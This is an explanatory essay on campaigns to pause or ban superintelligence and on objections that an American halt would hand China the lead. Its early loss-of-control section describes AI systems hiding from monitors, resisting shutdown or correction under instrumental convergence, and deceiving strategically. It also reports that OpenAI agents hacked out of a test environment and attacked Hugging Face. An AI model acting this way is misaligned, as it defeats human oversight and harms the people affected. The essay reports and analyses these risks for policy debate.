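# Calls to pause or ban superintelligence and the objections of China hawks

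## The dispute and its terms

Since 2023, scientists, campaigners and some politicians have asked companies or governments to stop, slow or forbid the development of the most capable artificial intelligence. The best-known appeals are a 2023 open letter calling for a pause, an October 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, and a September 2026 essay in which Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, asked the industry to slow down. The most common objection in the United States is that if American developers stop, Chinese developers will carry on and take the lead. Many who make this objection accept that AI is dangerous and support laws against its risks, but they disagree with the campaigners about how much the United States can safely restrain development while it has a rival.

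### Superintelligence and loss of control

Superintelligence usually means AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks. This definition appears in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a press release from the Future of Life Institute, the think tank behind the October 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence*. The statement's preamble uses a stricter definition, requiring that systems "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The difference would matter in a law, because a system that outperformed every human at most cognitive tasks but stayed weak in a few areas would meet the first definition and might not meet the second.

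The campaigners' greatest fear is loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review from February 2026, uses the term for scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Three conditions would all have to be met. The systems would need certain capabilities, such as hiding their behaviour from monitors, carrying out long plans and surviving attempts to shut them down. They would need a tendency to use those capabilities against people's intentions. And someone would have to deploy them with access to systems where they could do damage, such as cloud computing or financial systems.

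A machine might have such a propensity partly because developers cannot fully predict what a system will learn from the behaviour they reward in training. In one experiment that the review describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The other reason comes from an argument called instrumental convergence, which *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) summarises. It holds that a strongly goal-directed system will tend to try to gain resources, stay switched on and keep people from interfering, because these usually help it achieve whatever goal it has. A system with a slightly wrong goal therefore has a reason to stop people from correcting it. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems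 build more capable successors with little or no human work, would leave people less time to notice the problem.

Experts disagree widely. Some think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that AI will never gain the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Uuk and colleagues graded 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including strategic deception and self-preservation, on whether each study measured what it claimed to measure, covered the whole property and had findings that would hold outside the experiment. No study scored high on whether its findings would hold outside the experiment. The overall verdict was "weakly plausible", which describes the quality and direction of the evidence and is not a probability estimate. On autonomous replication, a system's ability to copy itself and keep running, the evidence was split,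 with one study for and one against.

Those studies covered systems available up to mid-2025. Gulf News' *Trump administration reluctant to slow AI, Democrats see urgent need* reports that in July 2026 agents built by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked out of a test environment and then attacked another company, Hugging Face. The incident did not meet the expert review's definition of loss of control, but the victim was a real company, whereas much of the earlier evidence came from artificial settings.

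### Pause, prohibition, pacing and two moratoriums

A pause is a temporary stop to training or developing the most advanced AI systems, known as frontier models. One country can pause alone (a unilateral pause), or several can pause under an agreement (a multilateral pause). A pause can also be conditional, meaning that it begins or continues only while a stated condition holds. Campaigners mostly want a multilateral pause. *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, an essay in the newsletter Astral Codex Ten, quotes the campaign group Pause AI, which asks primarily for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign.

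A prohibition is a legal bar on developing superintelligence, either permanent or until stated conditions are met. The October 2025 statement would keep the bar in place until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be done safely and controllably, and strong public buy-in. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures. Whether that description is fair depends on whether the conditions could ever be met. A prohibition would also leave all AI development short of superintelligence legal, while a pause on frontier training would stop work on the next model, however modest its advance.

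Pacing means deliberately slowing the development of the most capable models without stopping it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wants companies to improve capabilities more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". Under his plan, as described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, outside evaluators would work inside each company with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Training would continue throughout. Elon Musk, who runs the AI company xAI, endorsed a weaker interpretation of the idea, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. He said research was unlikely to slow, but companies could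 withhold new capabilities from the public.

The press also uses "AI moratorium" for the state-law moratorium, a proposed federal bar on AI laws made by US states, which would stop regulation and leave AI development alone. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how a ten-year version got into the 2025 budget bill before the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to one. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, had strongly backed it. House Speaker Mike Johnson said in September 2026 that the country would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. He meant a halt to AI development, as is clear from the Reuters report cited in Global Times' *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*. A politician can consistently favour the state-law moratorium and oppose a halt to development, since both positions leave developers free to proceed.

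### Who the China hawks are

A China hawk treats China as the main adversary of the United States and judges a policy, whatever its other aims, by whether it preserves the American lead. Wanting to keep that lead does not by itself make someone a hawk. *US lawmakers warn next revolution in AI race must be in America* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that lawmakers of both parties supported that aim at a congressional hearing in June 2026.

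A few months into Donald Trump's second term, AI policy researcher Hausenloy (2025) sorted the people shaping the administration's AI policy into three factions. All three make arguments about China, but for different ends.

National-security hawks see AI as the defining front in a new cold war. Hausenloy divides them into an "Accelerate America" camp, which wants faster permits and fewer rules for American laboratories, and an "Obstruct China" camp, which wants to keep chips, trained models and training methods from China. He argues that the more officials fear AI itself, the more they favour obstruction, because beating China is worth little if the United States then loses control of what it has built. In his account, the most extreme form of obstruction is an American offer to restrain its own superintelligence work in exchange for a verifiable agreement. Hawkishness could therefore in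 principle lead to a treaty, although Hausenloy names no official who had gone that far.

The technology industry's allies in government use the rivalry mainly as an argument against regulation. Hausenloy calls this faction the accelerationists and includes in it the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the companies Meta and Nvidia, and David Sacks, the investor whom Trump made his AI and crypto "czar". Cruz summarized their outlook bluntly on his podcast, saying that if killer robots were coming, he preferred American ones to Chinese ones. It is debatable whether the accelerationists are hawks, since Nvidia has lobbied against limits on chip sales to China and Sacks questioned Washington's consensus that selling AI chips abroad would harm the United States. Defenders of the sales reply that China has less reason to learn to make its own chips if it can buy American ones.

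The populist right distrusts large technology companies as well as foreign rivals. Its best-known voices include the podcaster and former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, the broadcaster Tucker Carlson and Marjorie Taylor Greene, who opposed the state-law moratorium as a congresswoman from Georgia. Woolf found that they and their allies had a wide range of motives: harm to children, lost jobs, states' rights and religion. Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's podcast, told him that building something greater than the human mind was "among the most blasphemous endeavors". Hausenloy adds that this faction rejects needless military escalation with China, so appeals to an arms race persuade it less. Distrust does not always lead to support for stopping, however. A group of Christian ministers who urged the White House to be cautious in May 2025 wrote that they did not want the AI revolution to slow.

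### The alliance over chips

National-security hawks and AI safety advocates worked together for years on export controls, the legal limits on selling advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment abroad. Frontier models need enormous computing power, and the Washington think tank CSIS judges in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that the gap in computing resources is almost certainly the largest single American advantage over China. Hawks therefore want to protect it. Dmitri Alperovitch, who chairs the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator, told a House panel in April 2026 that supplying China with cutting-edge AI chips was like selling rockets to the Soviets during the moon race, according to Bloomberg Law's *Congress Urged to Pass Stricter AI Export Controls Against China* (2026).

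Safety advocates also support export controls, but for different reasons. Many of them think it safer if fewer people control powerful AI, a motive that Silicon Ranch's *Export Controls Are AI Safety* separates from those of the China hawks and protectionists who back the same controls. Astral Codex Ten adds that a large lead in computing gives the United States more room to adopt safety rules, and that the tags that would let governments trace smuggled chips, as the hawks want, would also let them monitor the international pause that campaigners want.

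The alliance includes members of both parties and sometimes opposes the White House. Semafor's *Uncommon Bonds* (2025) found "dueling alliances across party lines" over the Biden administration's last round of controls. After the Trump administration loosened the rules in 2025, security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to the Commerce Secretary that the move was "a strategic misstep" (quoted in Phenomenal World, 2025). In April 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced a range of export-control bills, and China hawks rallied behind them, according to Inside AI Policy's *China hawks rally behind House action on tougher export controls* (2026). The Chip Security Act aims to stop illegal shipment and diversion of American chips to adversaries, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

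Supporting chip controls does not commit a China hawk to slowing American laboratories, because the controls hold China back and leave American developers free. Hawks and pause advocates are allies on chip controls, but they disagree about a pause, which would require the United States to give up part of its lead for the sake of caution.

### The China objection in four premises

Stated in full, the argument that an American halt would hand the lead to China rests on four premises.

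1. The United States leads. Its companies build the strongest models and have far more computing power than their Chinese rivals. Anthropic likewise writes that democracies hold a substantial lead in compute. Estimates of how long the lead is vary, but the objection needs only that there is something to lose.

2. An American halt would not slow China much. Chinese companies have their own engineers, data centres and models, and American law does not bind them. A close follower also gains from drafting, that is, from cheaper data and methods that others have already proved; one form is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the leader's outputs. China would lose some of these gains if the leader stopped. The premise is that it could advance without them.

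3. China would not halt, or would not keep an agreement. Beijing might refuse to sign, or it might sign and continue in secret where inspectors could not see what its data centres were running. Amodei, who wants a slowdown, told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to join, according to the Reuters report in Global Times.

4. Whoever arrives first will control the system and gain a decisive advantage. This premise joins a technical claim, that the winner's AI will obey the winner, to a strategic one, that its power will settle the contest. Trump compressed the strategic half into "whoever wins AI wins", a remark quoted by Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

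The first, second and fourth premises are enough to reject a unilateral pause, but rejecting a treaty also requires the third. People can make the objection without claiming that AI is safe. Kevin Hassett, who directs the White House's National Economic Council, acknowledged the risk of rogue AI in September 2026 but told interviewers that "the far bigger risk" was a malevolent actor with better AI than America's. Trump went further and called AI taking over the world a "HOAX", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread* (2026). His claim is a separate argument, because someone who believes it doesn't need China as a reason to keep developing AI.

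### The measures, from mildest to strictest

A range of measures lies between doing nothing and banning superintelligence, and a hawk may support several of them but reject the rest. The Straits Times' *Alarm over AI grows as a divided US Congress struggles to act* describes several of the measures before Congress in September 2026. The measures below are ordered roughly by how much each restrains American developers.

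| Measure | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Export controls | Sellers keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China | The Chip Security Act (Chatham House) |
| Incident reporting | Developers tell the government about dangerous events | California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act (Astral Codex Ten) |
| Testing | Developers check whether a model could, for example, hack infrastructure or help create biological weapons | A bipartisan Senate plan, still without a published text in mid-September 2026 (The Straits Times) |
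| Liability | Developers pay for harm that their systems cause | A wrongful-death suit by two parents against OpenAI (Woolf) |
| Shutdown capability | Developers keep the power to throttle, suspend or shut down a system | A bipartisan House bill (The Straits Times) |
| Pre-release approval | The government can block a release | Anthropic's proposal for official power to intervene in deployment, a close relative (Outlook India) |
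| Pause | Developers stop advanced work for a time | Representative Ro Khanna's call for a full pause on self-improving AI (Gulf News) |
| Ban | Developers may not build superintelligence | The October 2025 statement (Future of Life Institute) |
| Treaty | Several countries bind themselves to a pause or ban and enforce it | Pause AI's international pause (Astral Codex Ten) |

A measure's place in the table depends largely on whether it is compulsory. The security review that the US government introduced in August 2026 takes place before release, but it is voluntary, so it ranks as much milder than approval. Export controls come first, as the mildest measure, because they leave American AI development untouched, although they cost Nvidia sales. The treaty comes last because it adds foreign obligations and enforcement to the domestic stop. It is also the only measure in the table that would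 bind China to stop, so a hawk who rejects a unilateral pause could consistently accept a treaty, provided that inspectors could verify it.

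## The 2023 open letter and the first replies about China

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published its call for a pause. OpenAI released GPT-4, then the most capable model on the market, that same month. American senators, defence officials and technology executives replied within weeks, focusing mainly on China.

### The terms of the letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, immediately and for at least six months. It said the pause should be "public and verifiable, and include all key actors", and that governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange one quickly. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The protocols were meant to ensure that any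 system following them would be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

The threshold exempted most of the industry. Companies could keep selling GPT-4 and developing anything weaker, and the signatories wrote that they did not want to pause AI development in general. But there was no agreed measure of "more powerful than GPT-4". The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the date on the letter, suggested using training compute as a proxy and pausing training runs above a certain amount of compute, but did not propose a number.

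The letter contains no procedure for checking that anyone had paused. Its closest provision is a request for oversight of large pools of computing power, but this is listed among the institutions that developers and policymakers should build during the pause, so it would not have been in place when the pause began.

Six months was also a minimum. The organisers admitted in their answers to critics that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". They set no rule for when the paused work could resume, though their October 2025 statement did.

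The letter does not mention China or any other country, and the race it describes is between AI laboratories. "All key actors" would presumably include a Chinese laboratory training at that scale, and the signatories appealed to "governments" in the plural, but they did not address what should happen if one government refused. They asked everyone at the frontier to stop together, while most of the replies from Washington were about the United States stopping alone.

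### The signatories

The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the heads of several AI-focused organisations. Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories on the first day, including Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and Rachel Bronson, who ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also signed. By the end of March the organisers claimed that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed, and the institute's website now shows 31,810 signatures. The letter had leaked on social media before its release, and some of the early names were false, added maliciously by other people. The institute then tightened its checks.

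The companies that could have carried out the pause did not agree to it. Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, said he would not comply and preferred regulation (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn't support a 6-month A.I. pause*). In late April, Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who co-founded the institute, wrote that neither Sam Altman of OpenAI nor Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had accepted the proposal.

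### The Senate hearing of April 2023

On 19 April a Senate subcommittee heard three witnesses on military uses of AI. The transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), records that Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, brought up the letter. He considered it a greater risk to pause "while our near-peer competitors leap ahead of us", and he called AI the determining factor in all future great-power competition. He then asked whether competitors would ever consider taking a break, and what would happen if only the United States slowed down. His view rested on two of the objection's premises, that a halt would not hold rivals back and that the contest over AI is decisive.

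The first reply came from Jason Matheny, who ran the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that manages several federally funded centres. He relied on the premise about agreements, saying it would be "close to impossible" to broker an international pause that anyone could verify. This claim is more careful than saying Beijing would refuse or cheat, since it would hold even if Chinese leaders were sincere. He also doubted that democracies would know how to use the time during a pause.

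Other parts of Matheny's testimony weaken the premise that an American halt would barely slow China. He credited the export controls of October 2022 with at least delaying China's access to high-performance computing. Later in the hearing he said that AI applied to new cyber and biological weapons kept him up at night, and that the models would most likely have been stolen from the United States or built with American technology. He therefore thought "the strongest argument for a pause" was that American laboratories needed to improve their cybersecurity before adversaries stole their models. If he was right, continuing development would also create stronger American models for China to steal, a security risk that Rounds did not mention in his questions.

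Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data and defence company Palantir, asked what would be different in "five months and 29 days" apart from having ceded the advantage to the adversary. He assumed that the United States led and that China could use the time. He then gave a milder version of the premise that arriving first is decisive. He said China already required generative models to display socialist characteristics and not to enable the overthrow of the state, and he feared that AI built under such constraints could become the world's standard. This worry is about whose products spread. It doesn't depend on a single system being decisive, because a country can lose that sort of contest gradually and recover.

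Josh Lospinoso, who ran the cybersecurity company Shift5, said that adversaries would continue while the United States lost its leadership on ethics and norms and fell behind in military applications. None of the three told Rounds how far behind China was or how much ground it could make up in six months. Lospinoso came closest in his opening statement, when he cited a 2021 warning from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert body that Congress had set up, that China would surpass the United States within a decade if trends at the time continued. Six months is a real but small loss compared with a decade.

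Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, said "There is not going to be a pause" and that the only choice was whether to lead. But he then asked what regulation could do about the risks, and all three witnesses favoured some regulation. Matheny wanted a licensing regime, compulsory reports on large training runs and limits on releasing powerful models openly. He thought guardrails would help the United States keep its lead, because allies were looking to it for guidance. Sankar said he would welcome a regulatory approach, and Lospinoso called regulation "unfortunately" necessary. So by April 2023, people who rejected a pause because of China were already asking for rules on American developers.

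### The Pentagon and Eric Schmidt

Two weeks later the Defense Department's chief information officer, John Sherman, told a technology conference in Baltimore that he personally did not favour a six-month pause. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon CIO and CDAO* (2023) quotes his reason: "if we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas". Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023) reports that he also suggested a global halt would be virtually impossible to carry out. He repeated the argument in St. Louis on 24 May, warning of ceding AI hegemony to China or Russia, according to C4ISRNET's *Pentagon won't pause pursuit of AI, CIO Sherman says* (2023). His case depended almost entirely on the premise that rivals would not halt.

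Craig Martell, the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer, also spoke at the Baltimore conference and made a stronger claim about timing. He said that if the United States stopped for six months, "we're going to lose that leadership". That would be true only if the American lead was shorter than six months or so fragile that a short break would end it. DefenseScoop's account includes no evidence from him for either possibility.

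Martell also worried about a different danger than the institute did. He said that generative AI scared him "to death" because he feared people would trust it too much, without safeguards or any way to validate its output. He explicitly set aside the fear of something like Skynet, the machine that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films. A pause on training larger models does little about misplaced trust, since people can over-trust the models they already have. His opposition was consistent with his view of the risk, but he did not answer the argument about loss of control.

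Eric Schmidt's objection is harder for the campaigners to answer, because he accepted much of what they said. He had run Google from 2001 to 2011, and by 2023 he chaired the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Competition Policy International's *Ex-Google CEO Says Industry Must Develop 'Guardrails' For AI* describes as an organisation devoted to American competitiveness in AI and other new technologies. On 6 April he told the *Australian Financial Review* that he opposed a six-month pause "because it will simply benefit China". His argument assumes that America has a lead to lose and that China can advance without American help. He supported the second assumption in the same interview, quoted in Fox Business' *Former Google CEO says AI pause would 'simply benefit China'*, saying "China is very smart, they know what they are doing."

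In the same interview, Prakash reports, Schmidt said that concerns about AI might be understated, that large models develop behaviour "we don't understand", and that companies could end up in a race to the bottom. He wanted everyone to meet as soon as possible to discuss guardrails, and he preferred to let the industry write them because he thought the government's response would be clumsy. Voluntary guardrails depend on companies holding back, but in the race he described, each company is tempted to release too early because the others might. Two years later, Schmidt co-wrote a proposal to manage the rivalry with China through deterrence instead.

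Others used history to support the premise about agreements. Financial Advisor's *The Aliens Have Landed, and We Created Them*, a column, recalls that the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal to put nuclear research under international control, and kept working on biological weapons after the convention against them came into force in 1975. The columnist was responding to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who thought the letter asked for too little, and concluded that if AI was as dangerous as those weapons, six months would achieve little. The column also acknowledges some partial success, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970 limited the number of nuclear-armed states and the superpowers eventually reduced their arsenals, though this took decades.

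### The organisers' answers

Before any of these officials spoke, the institute had said on 31 March that six months was "not long enough" for other countries to catch up. It thereby accepted that the United States was ahead and disputed only how much of that lead it would lose. Some evidence at the time supported the institute's answer. The Chinese search company Baidu had launched its chatbot, Ernie Bot, that month, and investors were so disappointed that the company lost $3 billion in market value, according to Prakash.

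The answer holds only for a short pause. The organisers asked for at least six months and expected the governance work to take longer, and every extra month weakened the reassurance. Sankar's jibe about five months and 29 days is effective because a pause short enough to be safe against China might also be too short to accomplish anything. The organisers replied that a pause could at least "channel the political will" for slower work. They also compared the pause to the moratorium on recombinant DNA experiments, which scientists observed before agreeing on rules at Asilomar in 1975.

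Their second answer was that nobody "wins" by developing a system that nobody can control. Tegmark (2023) expanded on this in *The 'Don't Look Up' Thinking That Could Doom Us With AI*, published in *Time* six days after the Senate hearing. He wrote that "But China!" was the objection he heard most loudly. He called the contest "a suicide race" that only the AI would win, and asked why losing control to Chinese minds should be scarier than losing it to alien digital ones. This disputes the premise that whoever builds the system first will control it. If nobody can control it, a six-month lead is worth nothing. How persuasive this answer is depends on how likely one thinks loss of control is, and the officials had said almost nothing about that. Tegmark gave three dismissive sentences to the case in which the systems stay controllable and China builds them first.

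A separate essay in TIME questioned the arms-race comparison itself. It argued that when uncoordinated incentives push every player towards a bad result, the players do best to leave the game, and that people can do so by talking, making commitments and monitoring whether others keep them. Matheny doubted the last of these steps.

The organisers later also argued that China has its own reasons to be careful. Tegmark made this case in CNBC's *China's AI balancing act* (2024). Even if the United States didn't exist, he said, the Chinese government would have an incentive not to build artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most intellectual tasks), because it wants to stay in control. He said Musk had once warned Chinese officials that a superintelligence, not the Communist Party, would end up running the country. By Tegmark's account, the officials reacted strongly, and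 China issued its first rules on generative AI within a month.

The anecdote is weak evidence. China's foreign ministry had not confirmed it to CNBC. Sankar was already describing Chinese requirements for generative models to senators in April 2023, and those were about political content. A government can censor chatbots while paying for stronger ones, and CNBC calls AI a strategic priority for Beijing. Tegmark's argument does give Chinese leaders a motive to accept a joint pause, but it doesn't show that they would, and it doesn't help with verification.

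### Six months later

The six months passed without a pause. Tegmark told The Guardian in September 2023 that he had never expected the letter to stop the companies. He said many corporate leaders had privately wanted a pause but were trapped in a race to the bottom, and that "no company can pause alone". The hawks reason similarly about countries, but Tegmark drew the opposite conclusion, that somebody had to stop all the companies at once.

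In *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023), the Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, credited it with starting the global conversation about AI risk. The institute listed developments since the letter: a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law, hearings in Congress, emergency meetings at the White House and polls showing that Americans preferred a slowdown. It is hard to tell how much of this the letter caused. The European law was already in progress, and the institute had supported it before the letter came out. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, said in the same document that no new laws had passed.

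A year after the letter, Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) that the companies had, if anything, sped up, and he concluded that safety would have to be "imposed from the outside". He counted as progress the EU's AI Act, President Biden's executive order directing developers to share safety test results with the government, and the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries promised to cooperate on AI safety. Biden's order was similar to the reporting rules that Matheny had recommended to the Senate while arguing that an enforceable pause was out of reach, so the US government had moved towards the part of the agenda that the letter's critics could also support.

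Since spring 2023, American and Chinese developers have passed the GPT-4 threshold by a wide margin, so a pause on the letter's terms would now forbid routine work. China is also much closer to the United States than it was when Ernie Bot disappointed investors. According to the Center for Humane Technology, an American nonprofit, the model that the Chinese company DeepSeek launched in January 2025 showed that Chinese AI was nearly on par with the American frontier. The institute's assurance that six months was too short for anyone to catch up depended on a wider gap than that.

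## The Trump administration in 2025: restraint as a gift to China

Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and with it the requirement that developers share safety test results with the government. Three days later he replaced it with *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy, and to write an action plan within 180 days.

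Over the following year Trump's officials and their supporters made three claims about AI safety rules, often together: that the rules slow American firms down, that this gives China the lead, and that the people asking for the rules are serving China's interests or their own. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a rule can slow American firms and still leave them far ahead, and it can be a good rule even if the people who proposed it stand to profit.

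### What safety rules cost American firms

In the January order Trump described Biden's policies as "barriers to American AI innovation", and the White House (2025) called them "harmful" in a fact sheet the same day. The order doesn't name any company or project that the policies had held up. It also describes the United States as having long been at the forefront of AI. Biden's rules might have done damage later, but American companies were still in the lead when Trump replaced the rules after almost fifteen months.

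Vice President JD Vance said at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off", according to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). The summit was one of a series of international meetings that had begun with AI safety as its theme. Vance cited an estimate that the world would spend about $700 billion on AI in 2028, probably more than half of it in the United States, and he credited America's open regulatory environment. He also complained that European data protection law burdened smaller firms with endless compliance costs, and said that some had blocked European users to avoid them.

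Neither point is about safety rules for frontier models. Data protection law governs personal information, and American investment has several possible causes, including the strengths in chip design and advanced algorithms that Vance listed. Supporters nonetheless took the speech as a case against caution in general. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, published by R Street, a think tank that favours light regulation, praised the speech as a rejection of precautionary rules.

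Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, tried to estimate the cost of the safety bills under discussion in 2025, which were California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a federal proposal by the policy writer Dean Ball. The bills would require the largest developers to publish a safety policy and the rules their models follow, protect whistleblowers, test whether models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results to the government.

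He started with two nonprofits that already run similar tests on public models, METR and Apollo Research. He put their annual budgets at $5 million and $15 million, and allowed a large company $25 million for the same work. He expected training GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion, so testing would add at most 0.1 percent. People at AI laboratories told him that complexity, staffing and delay would matter more than the tests themselves, and suggested a total of 1 percent of training costs. He added perhaps another 1 percent for campaigners' likely next demands, such as outside audits. If the United States began with ten times China's computing power, the rules would reduce its effective lead to about 9.8 times.

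Alexander treats a tenfold advantage in compute as a lead of one to two years. If every doubling of compute is worth the same amount of time, a 2 percent increase in costs sets American companies back by three to six days. He concedes that his figure could be ten times too low and that ten such burdens might accumulate. If together they doubled the cost of training, the lead would fall to five times China's compute, a setback of roughly four to seven months, which is no longer trivial.

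The inputs are rough, since the 1 percent comes from people whom Alexander doesn't name and the training cost was a forecast. But he would have to be wrong by far more than a factor of two before these bills threatened the American lead. His estimate is a good answer to people who say that SB 53 helps China, but it doesn't address whether a pause would, because a pause would stop the training itself instead of making it slightly more expensive.

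Alexander also accepts that some regulation could help China. His example is Colorado's AI Act of 2024, under which schools, hospitals and businesses that use AI to make decisions must assess every year whether it discriminates. Small organisations might respond to such a rule by not using AI. He thinks China's best chance is to use AI more widely, putting slightly weaker models to work in factories, robots and drones while better American models only answer questions in data centres. Vance's complaint about European compliance costs is decent evidence against laws like Colorado's, but weak evidence against laws that apply only to companies spending billions on a single model.

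### From a slower America to a Chinese lead

The January order doesn't mention China, and Vance didn't name it in Paris either. He spoke of "authoritarian regimes" that had stolen AI and used it for military intelligence, surveillance and propaganda. He warned that countries buying subsidised cameras and 5G equipment from such regimes were chaining themselves to a master. His examples concern how China might use a lead in AI, but they don't show how quickly it would gain one if Washington regulated its own companies.

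His point about theft is compatible with safety rules. SB 53 requires large developers to report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and Alexander calls it the strictest existing AI cybersecurity regulation. In *Emergency blog post*, the former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage hoped that Vance's remarks signalled a bipartisan consensus on keeping American AI out of Chinese and Russian hands. A rule that prevented such theft could lengthen the American lead even if it cost the companies money.

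At the end of the summit, China signed the joint declaration and the United States refused to (Adamson and Madhani, 2025). China's signature gives campaigners little evidence that it would agree to a pause. The declaration endorsed general principles and bound nobody, so Beijing gave up nothing by signing and might still refuse to stop training models.

Vance came closest to making the full China objection in a May 2025 interview in Rome with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat. Vance said he had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which American and Chinese developers race towards superintelligence and risk losing control of it. He worried less about AI taking jobs than about teenagers becoming attached to chatbots and a world in which "there is no cybersecurity". Douthat then asked whether the American government would be able to pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control.

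Vance said he didn't know. He asked whether China would pause too, and whether Americans might otherwise find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." His answer contains two of the objection's premises, that China would not halt and that whoever gets there first gains decisive power. He put both as questions and gave no evidence for either.

Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *AI #117*, was pleasantly surprised. He treated Vance's answer as an opening bid to accept a pause if one became necessary and China joined in, though Vance did not go that far. Other readers were gloomier because a detailed warning about losing control had reached the vice president and he had come away thinking about China. Both reactions are reasonable. Vance did not reject a pause, and he was far less certain than Trump would be in September 2026, when Trump called AI takeover a hoax. But Vance's uncertainty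 about whether China would stop gave him a reason to find out, and he did not propose asking.

In July 2025 the White House published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* (2025), with an epigraph in which Trump called for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan's introduction, which the Center for a New American Security annotated in *Noteworthy* (2025), gives the reason: "Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (Ford 2025) identified the rival as China.

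A country wins the race to have the largest ecosystem by persuading others to adopt its chips, models and applications, much as Sankar had argued to the Senate in 2023. A country that fell a year behind would lose customers and influence, but it could win some of both back. In the race Vance feared, one side's AI ends up ruling the other side's people, so falling a year behind might be irreversible. A pause in frontier training is therefore much more dangerous if Vance is right about the race than if the plan's introduction is right.

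Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, took the argument to the UN Security Council in September 2025, saying that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to take central control of AI or govern it globally. The administration did not oppose every international arrangement, since Vance had called in Paris for international regimes that would foster AI instead of strangling it. Washington and Beijing could also negotiate a pause between themselves, without a UN body. Still, Kratsios's position made Vance's question harder to answer, because finding out whether China would keep a verified agreement requires discussing who would verify it.

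### The motives of safety advocates

Vance's accusation in Paris was about profit. He said that the people demanding the most aggressive regulation very often had "an incumbent advantage in the market", and that politicians should ask whether a safety rule would benefit the public or the incumbent. He named no company. Regulation could plausibly favor incumbents, because a large company can absorb legal costs that would ruin a small one. *Take JD Vance's AI Speech Literally*, a sympathetic commentary published by From the New World, went further and alleged "collusion" by leading AI companies in spreading a "Doomsayer" narrative.

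In October 2025 David Sacks, Trump's AI czar, wrote on X that Anthropic was using fear to pursue regulatory capture, or shaping the rules to its own advantage, and he blamed it for a rush of state laws that hurt start-ups. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, but that law's main duties fall on the largest developers, including Anthropic, and not on most start-ups. A company that wanted to burden its smaller rivals would ask for a law that covered them. Sacks had a better case against rules like Colorado's, or against conflicting laws in fifty states, which was the stated worry behind the state-law moratorium.

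Sacks also argued in August 2025 that the people he called "doomers" had wrongly expected one model to improve itself and leave the others behind, when the leading models were converging in performance. This convergence was some evidence against a sudden breakaway by one laboratory, but it doesn't show that people can control very capable systems, since several equally matched models could all be hard to control. It also weakens the case for racing, because a lead of a few months matters less if nobody can break away.

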